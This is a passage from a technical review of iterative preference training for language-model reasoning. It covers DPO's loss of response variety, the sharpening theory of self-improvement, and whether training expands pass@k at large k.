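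Both correct and incorrect responses also became less varied under all three methods. The team measured variety in wording, in meaning and, for GSM8K, in the equations the model used. DPO preserved slightly more variety in meaning than SFT did. The team calls this combination of rising accuracy and declining wider abilities "self-improvement reversal".

Lower variety in a model's responses isn't necessarily a problem for someone who wants one correct answer, but it matters for iterative training, which needs both right and wrong responses to form the next round's preference pairs. The theory of collapse predicts that variety will fall when the reference model is updated every round, but not by how much over four or five rounds.

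The team also tested GSM8K-trained models on algebra problems from MATH. Accuracy fell after repeated SFT and after the mixture, but rose after DPO. The gap between the easiest and hardest levels widened. The researchers take this to mean that DPO improved accuracy on easy problems at the expense of hard ones.

Their measure can't establish that. It subtracts accuracy on the hardest level from accuracy on the easiest, then divides the result by accuracy on the easiest. If accuracy rose from 50% to 60% on the easiest problems and from 10% to 11% on the hardest, the measure would worsen from 0.80 to 0.82 although the model had improved on both.

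### The sharpening theory

*Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) offers a theory of how a model can improve without outside feedback. Such training can't create information that the model lacks, but it can make hidden knowledge easier to use. The theory treats the model's most probable response as the target. A model can easily calculate the probability of a finished response, but finding the most probable one can be extremely hard.

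Greedy decoding may miss a model's most probable complete response. Suppose a model starts a solution with step A 60% of the time and step B 40% of the time. Two endings are equally likely after A, and only one is possible after B. The most probable response starts with B and has a probability of 40%, but greedy decoding chooses A and produces a response with a probability of 30%. Once a single response has more than half of the total probability, greedy decoding always produces it.

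Huang and colleagues call a model (ε, δ)-sharpened if, on at least a fraction 1 − ε of prompts, it gives the base model's most probable response a probability of at least 1 − δ. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.2, for example, the model must write that response at least 80% of the time on at least 90% of prompts. If several responses tie for most probable, their probabilities are added together.

One way to sharpen a model is to use the response's log-probability as its reward. The best policy under a KL penalty then gives each response a probability proportional to

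π_base(y)^(1 + 1/β)

If three responses start at 50%, 30% and 20%, the most probable one rises to 66% with β = 1 and to 99.6% with β = 0.1.

The cost depends on coverage, meaning how much probability the base model already gives to its best response, y\*. The coverage coefficient is

C = average over prompts of 1/π_base(y\*)

If the best response has a probability of 1 in 100 on half the prompts and 1 in 1,000 on the rest, C is 550. Huang and colleagues prove that if a method can only sample from the base model and look up probabilities, the number of samples it needs in the worst case is roughly proportional to C. SFT on the most probable of many samples comes close to this minimum.

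They also prove a guarantee for a relative of DPO that fits the gap between two responses to their difference in reward, much as IPO does. The guarantee needs only two responses per prompt, but it requires good coverage, and the most probable response must be clearly more probable than the next.

Deliberate exploration can remove the dependence on coverage. Huang and colleagues analyse XPO, a method that adds a bonus for exploring new responses. The number of samples needed then depends on how hard the set of possible models is to explore, and for some simple models it is exponentially smaller. The target is still the base model's own most probable response, so in this theory exploration reduces the samples needed to find hidden knowledge but doesn't add new knowledge.

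These theorems don't apply to a loop with an answer key, because the verifier supplies information the model may not have. A simpler form of the coverage problem remains, because the model learns nothing from questions it never solves. Ordinary iterative DPO has no exploration bonus, and Tu and colleagues describe its lack of exploration as a weakness in large-scale or long training.

The experiments by Huang and colleagues support part of the theory. Choosing the most probable of up to 50 responses often beat greedy decoding, but it sometimes picked short answers with too little reasoning. Their training runs used only SFT, which improved Phi-3.5-Mini's accuracy on MATH by 19% relative to greedy decoding. They did not test the DPO variant or XPO on language models.

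### The case for new ability

The best argument that preference training adds new ability is that gains on easy puzzles transfer to harder ones. After one round of training with true answers on puzzles with two or three people, Gemma 3 4B's accuracy on puzzles with six to eight people rose from 10.3% to 21.4%. The model can't have memorised solutions to the larger puzzles from this training.

Greater reliability could still explain the improvement. If a puzzle takes eight correct deductions in a row and the model gets each one right 75% of the time, it solves the puzzle 10% of the time. At 82.5% per deduction, it solves the puzzle 21% of the time. On long problems, becoming modestly more reliable at familiar steps can therefore look like learning a new skill.

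DPO-VP's training on mathematics also helped outside mathematics. Its average score on five further benchmarks rose from 46.0 to 51.4, close to the 52.0 and 52.7 of two models that the SimpleRL project trained by reinforcement learning. About four fifths of the gain came from the two coding benchmarks. The science score rose by one point and the score on a set of Chinese mathematics problems by 4.5. All these scores are based on one response per problem, so they don't show whether the model could have solved the same problems before training if given more attempts.

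The strongest evidence that training can expand the range of problems a model can solve comes from modified forms of reinforcement learning. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) trained five models, most of which had already been post-trained. In each of three rounds, they sampled 256 responses per problem to find the limit of what the model could solve. They fine-tuned the model on a teacher's solutions to 20 problems near that limit, then continued with GRPO.

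This raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points over the starting models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. But the teacher's solutions brought in outside knowledge, so the result doesn't show that a model can extend its own limits from right-or-wrong labels alone. Two of the three benchmarks also have only 30 problems each. Cai and colleagues cite earlier work in which longer, carefully controlled reinforcement learning expanded what models could solve.

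Other methods try to preserve variety without using teacher solutions. *SetPO* (2026) reports that its trained model beat the starting model on AIME 2024 at every k from 1 to 256. In *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025), one diversity-preserving setting beat the starting model and had the best pass@256 of the methods tested, but no method was best at every k. Greater variety came with some loss of single-attempt accuracy.

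He, Fried and Welleck explain that pass@k at large k improves when training makes rare correct solutions more likely. Suppose training multiplies a model's success rate on a problem by 1.2. If the rate was 1 in 2, pass@1 rises from 50% to 60% and pass@512 doesn't change. If it was 1 in 512, pass@1 hardly changes, but pass@512 rises from 63% to 70%. They found that GRPO mostly reinforced correct proofs that were already likely and almost never made the rarest ones more likely.

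They therefore reduced the reward for a correct proof by up to 25% if it was among the model's more likely attempts. This substantially improved results at large k but slightly worsened them at one or two attempts. In one pass through 9,600 training theorems, with 32 attempts at each, the original model solved 7,707, ordinary GRPO solved 7,860 and the best modified version solved 8,065. The decline at large k therefore results partly from how GRPO distributes its updates, and is not a fixed limit of learning from a verifier.

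### Would a preference loop do the same?

DPO with one pair per problem gives rarely solved problems more relative weight than GRPO does, which should help with hard problems. But if the training loop picks the preferred response at random from the correct ones, it will still choose common solutions more often than rare ones. It could favour the least likely correct response instead, but would then risk choosing more solutions that reached the right answer by bad reasoning.

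The form of the loss also matters. *Entropy Controllable Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) tested a variant of DPO with a setting that controls how widely the policy spreads its probability. The variant generally had better pass@k than standard DPO on GSM8K, but made almost no difference at large k on the coding benchmark HumanEval.

None of these preference-training studies ran many rounds and measured pass@k at the values of k where Yue and colleagues saw base models catch up. *Weak-Driven Learning* (2026) measured DPO up to k = 64 on Qwen3-4B-Base after an SFT warm-up, but compared DPO with another training method, not with the model before DPO. A better test would run DPO with ground-truth answers for many rounds and measure pass@256 after each one, using programming tasks or formal proofs, where lucky guesses are rare. A second version that favours rare correct solutions would show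 whether any narrowing comes from preference training itself or from the choice of pairs.
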